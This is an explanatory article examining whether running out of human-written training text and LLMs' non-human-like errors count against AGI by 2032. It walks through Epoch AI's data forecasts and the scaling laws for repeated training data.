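# Do training-data exhaustion and non-human-like errors count against near-term AGI?

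## What are the two arguments against near-term AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system that could take on nearly any mental task, as a person can. Some people expect it within a few years and others not for decades. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, Jensen Huang, both said they thought AGI was already here.

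Sceptics give many reasons to doubt near-term AGI, meaning AGI by about 2032. Two of them concern large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. First, LLMs learn from a finite stock of human-written text, and developers may soon have used all of it. Second, LLMs fail at some problems, a few of them very simple, in ways that people do not. The question is whether either fact is a good reason for doubt.

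People disagree partly over what AGI means. Neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), and researchers have no generally accepted test. In Scientific American's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, George Musser wrote that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Opinion also changes quickly. In an update to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes how many experts, after a sceptical 2025, suddenly began in early 2026 to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems. A technical dispute over whether the present way of building LLMs can lead to AGI underlies both the disagreement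 about definitions and the changes in opinion.

### How developers build a language model

An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict text. The text is first split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token averages about 0.8 of an English word, so a 100,000-word novel is around 125,000 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns much more than spelling and grammar. For example, it can use context to tell whether "bill" means an invoice, a proposed law or a duck's beak (Science News, *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding*).

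This first stage, pre-training, uses most of the text. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses, on people's preferences between answers, and on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the result.

During pre-training, a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers enlarge the model and its training text together. A scaling law is a formula fitted to measurements of this error. It gives the expected error for a model of a certain size trained on a certain number of tokens. Each further reduction in error requires multiplying the previous resources rather than adding a fixed amount, so the demand for text grows quickly. Developers have to increase size and text together because a very large model trained on too little text wastes much of its capacity. The formula covers only error at predicting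 text, so developers can't use it to determine which jobs a model will be able to do at a given level of error.

### Two definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on the work a system does, regardless of how it acquired its skills.

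The other definition is based on the ability to learn new things. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet described intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge and amount of experience. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs Chollet's puzzle tests, applies this idea to AGI in *ARC-AGI Series*, defining it as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". ARC Prize considers the automation of most valuable work a useful goal but the wrong measure of intelligence. Like Chollet, it argues that a developer with unlimited training data can "buy" any level of skill, and that skill acquired this way is little evidence of how the system would handle something its makers had not foreseen.

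How much a given limit matters depends on the definition of AGI. Suppose a model needs a thousand times as many examples as a trainee lawyer to learn to draft contracts. Under the work definition, this makes training more expensive, but the developer only has to train the model once and can then copy it as often as it likes. The limit is an obstacle only in jobs for which that many examples don't exist. Under the learning definition, the system is not AGI however many contracts it drafts, because it needs so many more examples than a person does.

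A shortage of text, by contrast, could delay AGI defined by the work it can do, because it could stall a developer who relies on more data to add skills. But a system that learned as efficiently as a person would need far less text than LLMs have already had. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be one that "has read far less than us" and still learns better. Researchers lack a method for building such a system, and more web pages would not supply one.

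Whether unreliability counts against near-term AGI also depends on the definition of AGI. A model that gets one invoice in fifty wrong may be useless to an accounts department but still learn an unfamiliar game as fast as anyone.

### The argument from data

Set out in steps, the data argument runs:

1. LLMs have improved mainly because developers have scaled them up.
2. Further scaling needs more human-written text.
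3. That text is running out.
4. Nothing will replace it in time.
5. So AGI is not near.

Hardly anyone disputes that the supply of training text is finite, though people disagree about when it will run out. The argument depends much more on the claim that nothing will replace that text, because there are several candidates. A model can train on the same text more than once, train on new text written by other models, or practise on tasks that software checks, where the training signal comes from success or failure instead of text. If one of these works well enough, progress can continue even if the text runs out when predicted.

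The argument also assumes, though its proponents seldom say so, that the models developers can build before the text runs out will fall short of AGI, even with any other improvements developers find. The scaling law cannot settle whether this is true, because it relates the amount of training text to prediction error but doesn't specify how low that error must be for a model to do nearly all cognitive work.

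### The argument from errors

The second argument starts from what LLMs get wrong:

1. A general system would carry a skill over to a changed or new problem.
2. LLMs fail at this where people succeed.
3. Scaling does not cure the failure.
4. So LLMs are not close to being general.

In an early test reported by Science News, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and her co-author Martha Lewis asked people and LLMs questions like "If *abcd* becomes *abce*, what should *ijkl* become?" People almost always end the new string with *m*, and so do LLMs. When Mitchell and Lewis shuffled the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, people still did well, but the GPT models of the time did worse, as if they had learned the order of one particular alphabet without the idea of "next in order". Those models are several generations old, so the result illustrates the premise but cannot by itself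 show that it holds today.

This argument depends on errors in which a model clearly has a skill but loses it when a detail that shouldn't matter changes. Forgetting the capital of Chad doesn't count, because people have gaps in their knowledge too. For the comparison to hold, people must also have been tested on the changed problem, under similar conditions, and handled the change.

The conclusion is also narrower than the data argument's, since it concerns only LLMs and sets no date. To conclude that AGI is not near, a sceptic must also claim that no other kind of system, and no combination of an LLM with other software, will achieve AGI by about 2032.

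### Bouchard's combined case

Yarrow Bouchard combines both arguments in a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum and gives near-term AGI an unusually low probability. In October 2025, *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025) put the chance of AGI within seven years at significantly less than 0.1%. Three weeks later, *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025) repeated the figure for the period to the end of 2032 and added that, on reflection, Bouchard's best guess might be below 1 in 10,000.

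The October post mostly lists signs that AGI is not near. Bouchard argues that scaling is producing smaller gains, and that training text may run out by about 2028, according to a median estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. He also argues that LLMs still fail at tasks that would be easy for them if they were intelligent. For example, in an April post, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, Yarrow (2025) complained of models that did not grasp that an event in 2025 could not have caused one in 2024.

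The November post ties the strands together. General intelligence, on Bouchard's account, is the ability to learn quickly from little, and current systems learn very slowly; the post's main example is a game-playing program that needed more than 2,500 times as much practice as a professional player. Those who expect AGI soon must therefore be counting on brute force, with enough data and computation to swamp the difference. Bouchard gives several reasons why it cannot work:

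- Energy is one. Bouchard cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up the reinforcement learning of LLMs by as much again would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.
- For many skills the data does not exist. Hardly any transcripts of psychotherapy sessions are available, because the sessions are private, and high-stakes negotiators do not publish theirs.
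- AI systems cannot yet learn from video in the way that LLMs learn from text, and Bouchard thinks an AGI would have to see.
- Most work keeps changing. Opponents who meet the same game-playing program often enough learn to beat it, and a system that needs thousands of times more practice than they do cannot keep up.
- Even where text is plentiful, LLMs generalise so weakly that, Bouchard wrote, they had never produced a correct and novel idea in any field.

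The two arguments support each other. Because LLMs generalise poorly, they can improve only by training on more data, which is in short supply. If they carried skills over as people do, they could manage with the text they have, and if developers had unlimited text on every subject, they could cover so many cases that weak generalisation would seldom show. But Bouchard does not rely wholly on this link, and doubts that even a millionfold increase in data and computation would make LLMs generalise.

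The best support for a figure below 0.1% is the number of obstacles. In a third post, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Bouchard lists six: planning in nested steps, learning continually after training ends, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. If AGI requires solving all six, and LLMs have made no progress on any, as Bouchard maintains, then solving them all within a few years would be remarkable. But a number that low leaves almost no room for error at any step of the argument. Someone who is 95% sure that nothing can replace human text still allows a 5% chance that something can. That is fifty times Bouchard's upper limit, so the other obstacles have to account for the difference. The same post describes the underlying judgement about timing as "a vague intuition" drawn from progress on the six problems, which is hard to reconcile with odds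 of a thousand to one or longer. When asked in the comments on the October post why a new approach could not get from first paper to AGI in seven years, Bouchard again cited an intuition from watching the field.

The claim that LLMs never produce a new idea has since become harder to defend. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster scoring predictions made that January describes AI proving dozens of esoteric theorems. The forecaster had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal and judged that prediction wrong, though on a second look the result was less clear. The point about slow learning still stands, since a system that can prove theorems may still have needed an enormous amount of text to learn how.

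The argument also depends heavily on Bouchard's definition of AGI. The October post defines it as a system with at least human levels of data efficiency, reliability, adaptability and creativity, and Bouchard adds that only such a system could plausibly automate all human labour. If that is true, a limit on how well AI learns also limits the work it can do. If a fast, cheap but inefficient learner can do most jobs anyway, the very low probability applies to AGI defined by learning ability and is little guide to whether AI will automate human labour.

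### Marcus and Chollet

Two better-known critics defend parts of the case on other grounds. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Gary Marcus relies on an argument he has made since 1998: neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it. More text would widen that range without removing its limits, so his argument depends little on whether the text runs out. Marcus also wants AGI to do more than match people, by combining human adaptiveness with the reliability of a computer. He therefore grants that plenty of people fail the same puzzles as LLMs, but doesn't accept this as a defence of LLMs. He concludes that LLMs are not a direct route to AGI, but leaves open that other neural networks, especially ones that work better with explicit symbols, may do better.

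Chollet objects to relying on training data to give models skills, and his objection would hold even if the supply of data were endless. When ARC Prize launched its competition, it announced that more scale would not enable LLMs to learn new skills and that the field needed new architectures or algorithms. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from January, still found the reasoning of the leading models "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that it depended on how well their training had covered the subject. This doesn't establish when AGI will arrive, because a new architecture might take three years to find or thirty.

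### When a limit counts as evidence

Even a real limit may be poor evidence about when AGI will arrive. An observation counts against near-term AGI, meaning AGI by about 2032, only if it is less probable when AGI is near than when it is not. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the observation is under one of these hypotheses than under the other. Suppose today's models would fail some test in 60 of 100 worlds where AGI is near and in 90 of 100 where it is not. The ratio is then 90 to 60, or 1.5, and a forecaster who sees the failure should multiply the odds against near-term AGI by 1.5. If the failure were equally likely in both, the ratio would be 1 and the forecast should not change. A system some years short of AGI has faults by definition, so a forecaster should ask whether a given fault would be expected even shortly before AGI.

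The data argument depends on whether human-written text will run out soon, whether models gain little from text they have already seen, and whether both model-written text and practice on checkable tasks will fail to fill the gap. The error argument depends on whether models still make mistakes when a familiar problem changes slightly or a puzzle is new to them, whether people make the same mistakes, and whether a general system must learn as efficiently as people do. The simplest premise to check is that text will run out soon, which depends on how many tokens of human text exist and how fast developers are using them.

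## How much human text is there, and when will it run out?

The 2028 date that Bouchard and many others cite comes from a forecasting model built at Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated how much human-written public text developers could train on and how fast they were using it up. People now cite the heavily revised 2024 version.

The model compares the size of the largest training datasets with the data stock, which is the human-written public text that developers could use for training, measured in tokens. Data exhaustion is the point at which a single training run would use the whole stock. Later training runs could reuse the text, but developers could no longer make each new dataset much larger by adding human text, as they had for years.

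### Counting the text on the web

Nobody has a full list of web pages, so Villalobos and colleagues use Google's index as a stand-in and put it at about 250 billion pages. For the length of a page they turn to Common Crawl, a free archive of scraped web pages that most open training datasets draw on. Its average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text once the code and formatting are gone, and a token takes up about four bytes. The stock of text on the indexed web is then:

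250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page × ¼ token per byte ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published median is somewhat higher, at 510 trillion tokens, because the researchers ran a simulation that drew each quantity from a range instead of multiplying the central values. The range for the number of pages was 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. At 125,000 tokens per novel, 510 trillion tokens would fill about four billion novels.

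As a check, they also estimated the amount of text from the number of people writing it. They used user statistics from the big platforms to estimate that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They then scaled that amount to the number of internet users in each year and added up the years. The total is much larger because it includes the deep web, the pages that search engines cannot reach, such as most Facebook posts.

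| Source | Median estimate (trillion tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images | 300 | none given |
| Video | 1,350 | none given |

The last two rows convert pictures into text at about 30 tokens for an image or a second of video.

New writing adds little to the stock of text each year, though the evidence on growth conflicts. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, while people have kept publishing pages and old links have stopped working. Villalobos and colleagues settled on growth of between 0 and 10% a year.

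### From raw text to usable text

Much of the web is of little use for training. Researchers have no standard measure of text quality, so Villalobos and colleagues compare datasets by how well models perform when trained on equal amounts of each. They used two experiments from 2023 to estimate how much web text is usable. Guilherme Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates and poor text from Common Crawl and found that the remaining 5 trillion tokens made better training material than hand-picked collections. Max Marion and colleagues filtered part of Common Crawl more strictly, and their models did best when trained on about 10% of the original text. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance.

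The second adjustment raises the estimate, because a model can keep learning from the same text over several passes, though it learns less each time. An experiment by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues suggested that repetition could make a dataset worth 3 to 15 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues capped the gain at 5 times, since reaching 15 would take far more passes than developers normally use.

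With both adjustments, Epoch AI estimates the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Mid-range values for the adjustments give the same figure, since a fifth of 510 trillion is about 100 trillion, and repetition triples that to 300 trillion. The amount of distinct, usable text is therefore closer to 100 trillion tokens, and the rest of the estimate comes from training on that text more than once.

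### When demand meets supply

For the demand side, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. Training datasets grew about 2.4-fold a year, and by 2024 the largest held roughly 10 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3, for example, used 15 trillion. If growth continues at that rate, the number of years *t* until a dataset reaches 300 trillion tokens is given by:

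10 × 2.4^*t* = 300, so *t* = ln 30 / ln 2.4 ≈ 3.9 years

Counting from 2024, that is about 2028.

A trend cannot continue if developers run short of chips or electricity, so the researchers made a second projection from the computation they expected to be available. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, parameters being the model's adjustable numbers. For a given amount of computation, a model does best with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Together these rules give the best dataset size for a training budget of *C* operations:

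*D* = √(20*C* / 6)

The two projections agree until about 2030, after which the second slows. Villalobos and colleagues gave them equal weight. In the median forecast, the largest dataset catches up with the stock of human text in 2028, when both are around 400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's 80% interval for that year is 2026 to 2032.

That interval is narrow given the tenfold uncertainty about the stock, because demand grows so fast. Doubling the stock delays exhaustion by only nine or ten months, since datasets more than double every year. Even a stock of 1,000 trillion tokens would last only about five years from 2024. The growth rate matters more. The data fit anything from about 1.9-fold to 3-fold growth a year, and over that range the 3.9 years becomes anywhere from 5.5 to 3.1. The trend also comes from a hand-picked list of notable models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026)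 also draws on Epoch AI's list and warns that it is not a census.

Developers can also bring the date forward by overtraining, which means training a model with fewer parameters on more text to make up for its size. A smaller model costs less to run, so a company that expects many users may choose to do this. Overtraining by a factor of 5 means using 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20. If total computation stays the same, the model shrinks by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, and the dataset grows by the same factor, which moves exhaustion to 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 takes ten times as much text and moves exhaustion to 2025.

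Epoch AI calculated that overtraining by as much as 100 times could maximise profits, depending on how much extra use a better model attracts. Meta overtrained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by nearly 100 times, but the 70-billion-parameter version by only about 10 times. Overtraining the biggest models is expensive, and by the end of 2025 no developer had disclosed a dataset near 300 trillion tokens.

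### Why the forecast moved by four years

The 2022 version of the model forecast that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. It put the stock of such text at about 10 trillion tokens, split roughly evenly between web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Epoch AI attributes the later date to two findings. Penedo's finding in favour of filtered web text over curated collections raised the estimate of high-quality data fivefold. Muennighoff's finding on repeated passes over the same data raised the effective stock by another factor of 2 to 5.

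The estimated stock of text rose about thirtyfold, from 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion. If dataset sizes grow 2.4-fold a year, developers need nearly four years to use thirty times as much text, which explains the whole shift in the forecast date from 2024 to 2028. The 2022 forecast was about right on demand, since the largest datasets reached 10 trillion tokens in 2024, but they then grew past the supposed limit.

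This record should make people cautious about the new date, but it does not mean the date will keep moving later. The same two findings can raise the stock further only by a limited amount. If developers can now use about a fifth of web text, learning to use all of it would multiply the stock by five, enough to cover less than two years of growth in demand. Another long delay would require a different source of training data or slower growth in demand.

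### What developers have disclosed since

If datasets had kept growing at the old rate from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, the largest would hold about 58 trillion in 2026, but the published figures are lower. In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek-AI (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its two new models and 32 trillion for the smaller. In 2025, Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3, and Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, counting images as well as text.

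These totals may overstate how much human text the developers used. A count of training tokens includes every repeat of the same page, and it can include text that models wrote. Alibaba, for example, added model-written text to Qwen3's training set.

Dataset size grew about 1.5-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion in 2026. If the largest datasets now hold about 33 trillion tokens and growth returns to 2.4-fold a year, they will reach 300 trillion around the end of 2028. If growth stays at 1.5-fold, they will reach it in late 2031. Both dates fall inside Epoch AI's interval, but the later one would put exhaustion near the end of the period that matters for near-term AGI.

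Slower growth in training token counts could mean that good text is already getting harder to find, or that developers see better uses for their computation than training on more web pages. Token counts alone don't show which explanation is right, so a sceptic who takes the slowdown as a sign of shortage needs other evidence.

The counts do show how much a developer can achieve without using the whole stock. DeepSeek estimates that its larger model trails the leading closed models by three to six months in reasoning. The model was trained on about a third of the 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text in Epoch AI's estimate, or a ninth of the stock with repeats. How its training compares with the 20-token rule depends on which parameters are counted, because the model has 1.6 trillion but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained on about 20 tokens per parameter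 if all of them are counted, or about 670 if only those in use are counted, which would be heavy overtraining. The rule comes from models that use every parameter for every token, so it doesn't settle which count is the right one here.

The largest gap in the evidence is that closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish token counts for their leading models. Villalobos and colleagues had to infer the size of GPT-4's dataset from its estimated training computation, and arrived at about 13 trillion tokens. This method is less reliable now because it assumes that the developer did not overtrain the model. The Stanford HAI report found that the most capable models are now among the least transparent, according to MediaWell's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). OpenAI has published one related series of measurements, the perplexity of its base models over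 time, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and it could fall because of more text, a larger model or a better training method. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a closed laboratory is training on 60 trillion tokens or 150 trillion.

### "Peak data" and the AI100 report

The best-known statement that text was running out came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company. "We've achieved peak data," he told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024. He compared data to a fossil fuel, since there is only one internet, and predicted the end of pre-training as developers then practised it. His forecast was early with respect to dataset size. DeepSeek's previous main model, released that same month, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, less than half of what its successor used. He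 was more accurate about what developers would turn to, which he said would include model-written data and more computation when a model answers.

In November 2026 the expert panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford-hosted project that assesses the field every five years, reached a similar view. The first of its twelve main findings, reproduced by Smith (2026) in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, is that scaling powered the main advances of the past five years but "is running into data and compute constraints", which is shifting the frontier towards reasoning and computation at the time of use. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, describes the data constraint more narrowly, as a shortage of new, high-quality data, and reports that the panel expects the next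 phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

The panel had twelve members, including Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook. Its judgement is good evidence that the shortage is a concern in the field, but weaker evidence that AGI is far off, because the finding gives no date or token count and the panel does not infer a slowdown from it. The panel's twelfth finding is that, if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did.

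Repeated warnings about data can also look like more evidence than they are. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that high-quality public text could run out within six years. Data Stewards' *AI summer, data winter* describes a passage on "peak data" in Stanford HAI's report, which mentions projections of exhaustion between 2026 and 2032. That range exactly matches Epoch AI's interval. A forecaster who counts these as separate estimates is probably counting one model several times.

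### Text that developers cannot easily use

Epoch AI's stock includes pages whose owners may not want developers to have them. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated crawlers to stay away, but crawlers can ignore it. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined the sites behind C4, a widely used training dataset drawn from Common Crawl. Within about a year, owners had used robots.txt to close off at least 5% of all tokens in C4, and at least 28% of those from its most important and best-maintained sites. Terms of service restricted crawling on 45% of C4.

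If developers lost 45% of the whole stock, they would run out about eight months sooner. The loss of quality could matter more, because the owners of the best sites are the quickest to block crawlers. Developers can still pay for some of this text. Reddit, for example, agreed in 2024 to license its users' posts to Google for a reported $60 million a year. Licensing favours the richest developers, but the text still counts towards the total that somebody could train on.

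Shortages are far worse in some languages than in others. Stan reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, while English makes up nearly half. If Chinese has a similar share of the text, the indexed web holds about 7 trillion tokens of Chinese before filtering and perhaps 1.3 trillion afterwards. Much of what people write in Chinese is inside apps such as WeChat and Douyin, whose owners do not share it with other developers, and publishers have begun to ban AI training. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028 in fields including manufacturing, healthcare and robotics.

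DeepSeek nevertheless built its 2026 models in these conditions. By the rough figures above, Chinese web text could have supplied only a small part of its 33 trillion tokens, so much of the models' ability in Chinese probably comes from text in other languages and from code. This counts against the simplest form of the data argument, in which each skill needs its own large supply of text. The shortage is likely to matter more in subjects where knowledge from other sources does not carry over, such as Chinese law or local history. The government's plan is also meant to address a shortage that Epoch AI did not measure, that of records of industrial and medical work, which seldom appear on the public web in any language.

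### Private text, images and video

The largest reserve of unused human text is private. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms together hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens, and messaging apps a similar amount. With the indexed web, that could bring the raw total to 3,000 trillion, which would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. They doubt that developers will get much of it. Training on private messages would gravely violate their writers' privacy, the text is probably low quality, and it is split among rival companies. A company that owns a large platform is better placed than the others, but it still has only its own share.

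Developers could also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is close to 90 trillion tokens, nearly as much as all the usable text on the indexed web. Even if every word were good enough to keep, the text would delay exhaustion by less than a year at the old growth rate. Paying for text makes more sense for a narrow skill, where a small amount of expert writing may fill a gap.

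Images and video together come to 1,650 trillion tokens in the table above, three times the text on the indexed web. Even if a model learned as much about language from a token of video as from a token of text, and developers could filter and reuse video in the same way, the extra supply would last less than two years. Villalobos and colleagues conclude that these stocks are too small to prevent a bottleneck.

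There is little evidence on whether pictures and sound improve a model's language at all. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023), Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters on seven kinds of data, including text, images, speech and code, alone and in pairs. In small models, learning one kind of data often made the model worse at the other. This effect faded with larger models and more data, and a 30-billion-parameter model trained on speech and text beat models trained on either one alone. This supports the idea that other data can help with language. But the training runs used at most 100 billion tokens, hundreds of times fewer than DeepSeek-V4's, and they do not show how many tokens of video it takes to replace one of text.

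There is even more scientific data. Villalobos and colleagues cite a forecast that laboratories would produce between 2 million and 40 million terabytes of genetic data a year by 2025. Epoch AI left such data out of its estimate of the stock because nobody had shown that it was useful for training language models.

### After a run uses the whole stock

Scaling can continue after a developer runs out of new text, because the developer can keep enlarging the model while the dataset stays fixed. Epoch AI calls this undertraining. It calculates that, with the dataset held at 300 trillion tokens, undertraining can yield as much improvement as a hundredfold increase in computation would if text were unlimited. Beyond that, enlarging the model adds almost nothing. Before text runs out, computation has to grow with the square of the dataset, or nearly sixfold a year, so a hundredfold increase corresponds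 to about two and a half years of progress at that pace. The same progress would cost more through undertraining, which uses computation inefficiently, but a developer that ran short of text in 2028 could keep improving its models into the early 2030s.

Villalobos and colleagues, who made the forecast, do not expect a lasting halt either. They think developers will probably overcome the bottleneck through model-written data, learning from other kinds of data and more efficient training. They also cite Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who in 2023 put the chance that a lack of data would stall scaling at 10%. Neither opinion is proof, and Amodei's company depends on continued progress. Whether they are right depends on how well each substitute for new text works. The cheapest is to train on the same text again.

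## How much can a model still learn from text it has already seen?

The simplest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text again. Epoch AI's estimate already allows for some gain from this. Whether developers can get much more depends on how a model's error falls as the amount of text grows, and on how much less the model learns from a repeated page than from a new one.

### The scaling law

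In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*L* is the loss, the usual measure of prediction error. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. *E* is the lowest loss any model could reach, and it is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is how much having too few parameters, *N*, adds to the loss, and the third is how much having too few training tokens, *D*, adds. The published value of *E* is 1.69, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 18% each time.

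The Chinchilla law is named after a 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann's team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Earlier flagship models such as GPT-3 were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

The published constants for the data term are *B* = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's, the term is:

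410.7 / (15 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 0.084

Increasing the training text twentyfold, from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens, lowers the loss by less than 0.05. Unlimited text would lower it by only about another 0.036.

Those constants are slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, and their fitting software had stopped too early, as they later confirmed. The corrected fit has *B* ≈ 2,085 and β ≈ 0.366, which makes the data term about 0.032 at 15 trillion tokens and 0.011 at 300 trillion. It also gives an ideal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which Hoffmann's team had used for Chinchilla, whereas their published constants give about 70. The refit is therefore the better guide, but 300 trillion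 tokens is still 600 times the largest dataset in the experiments, so both versions are extrapolating.

If the dataset cannot grow, the third term stops falling, and the loss levels off at *E* + *B* / *D*^β instead of *E*, however large the model becomes. Under the refit, the difference is only 0.011 for a dataset of 300 trillion tokens, but this does not necessarily mean that running out of text at that point would have little effect.

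That conclusion doesn't follow, because loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens are easy. Suppose one token in a hundred is the decisive step in a calculation, and a model's probability for the right token there rises from 10% to 90%. Its average loss falls by (ln 9) / 100, or 0.022, which is about the whole improvement the refit predicts between 15 trillion and 300 trillion tokens. But the same improvement could come from making every correct token 2% more probable, which would leave nearly all the model's answers unchanged.

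Small differences in loss can even point the wrong way. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained two models on the same 500 million tokens with equal computation. The one that predicted ordinary text better, with a perplexity of 19.3 against 20.4, did slightly worse on a set of 19 language tasks. (Perplexity rises and falls with loss.)

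### The value of repeated passes

The Chinchilla law assumes that every token is new. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that the law therefore gives the same prediction for a given number of tokens, whether they are all new or come from repeating a smaller dataset.

For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters, comparing models that had equal computation but different amounts of distinct text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. Up to about four passes, there was also no significant difference on language tasks. Further passes helped less and less, with useful gains up to about 16.

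They summarised this by calculating how much fresh text would be as useful as the repeated text. With *U* distinct tokens and *R* repeats after the first pass, the effective amount of data is:

*D′* = *U* + *U* × *R*\* × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*))

The constant *R*\* came out at about 15.4, which means that each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before. Four passes are three repeats, so the effective data is:

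*U* × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4))] ≈ 3.7*U*

Training on the same dataset four times gives a model nearly the benefit of four fresh datasets of that size. Sixteen passes are worth 10.6 fresh datasets, and forty are worth 15.2. After forty passes, another pass adds only about 8% of what a fresh dataset would, and the total benefit can never exceed that of 16.4 fresh datasets.

By the formula, Epoch AI's estimate already includes a little over three passes through 100 trillion distinct tokens, which captures most of the gain available before repetition becomes much less useful. Sixteen passes would raise the effective stock to about 1,060 trillion tokens and delay exhaustion by nearly a year and a half at the old 2.4-fold annual growth rate. But training on a repeated token takes as much computation as training on a new one, so the developer would need enough computation for 1,600 trillion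 tokens.

Developers can also supplement scarce text with computer code. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of their English training text with Python programs and found no loss of performance on English tasks. Performance on two tasks, one of which tests reasoning, improved as soon as they added code. They calculated that doubling a dataset with code and then training on it four times should be about as good as having eight times as much text.

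The formula allows repetition to become useless but never harmful, because Muennighoff and colleagues left out runs in which too much repetition made the loss rise. The loss of one of their models rose after 44 passes. The formula also covers only repetition of a whole dataset. They cite an earlier experiment by Danny Hernandez and colleagues in which repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times significantly damaged a model.

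### Overfitting and weight decay

Repetition does harm through overfitting: a model learns accidental details of its training text, and its predictions about other text get worse. Lovelace and colleagues add a term for this to the Chinchilla law. They trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, for up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their law is:

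*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / (*U* × (1 + *R*))^β + *P* × *R* × *N* / *U*

The third term counts a repeated token as new, and the last adds a penalty that grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to the text. A version with more constants fits better, and in it, each extra pass does more harm than the one before. Both versions also fit Muennighoff's published results better than the effective-data formula does.

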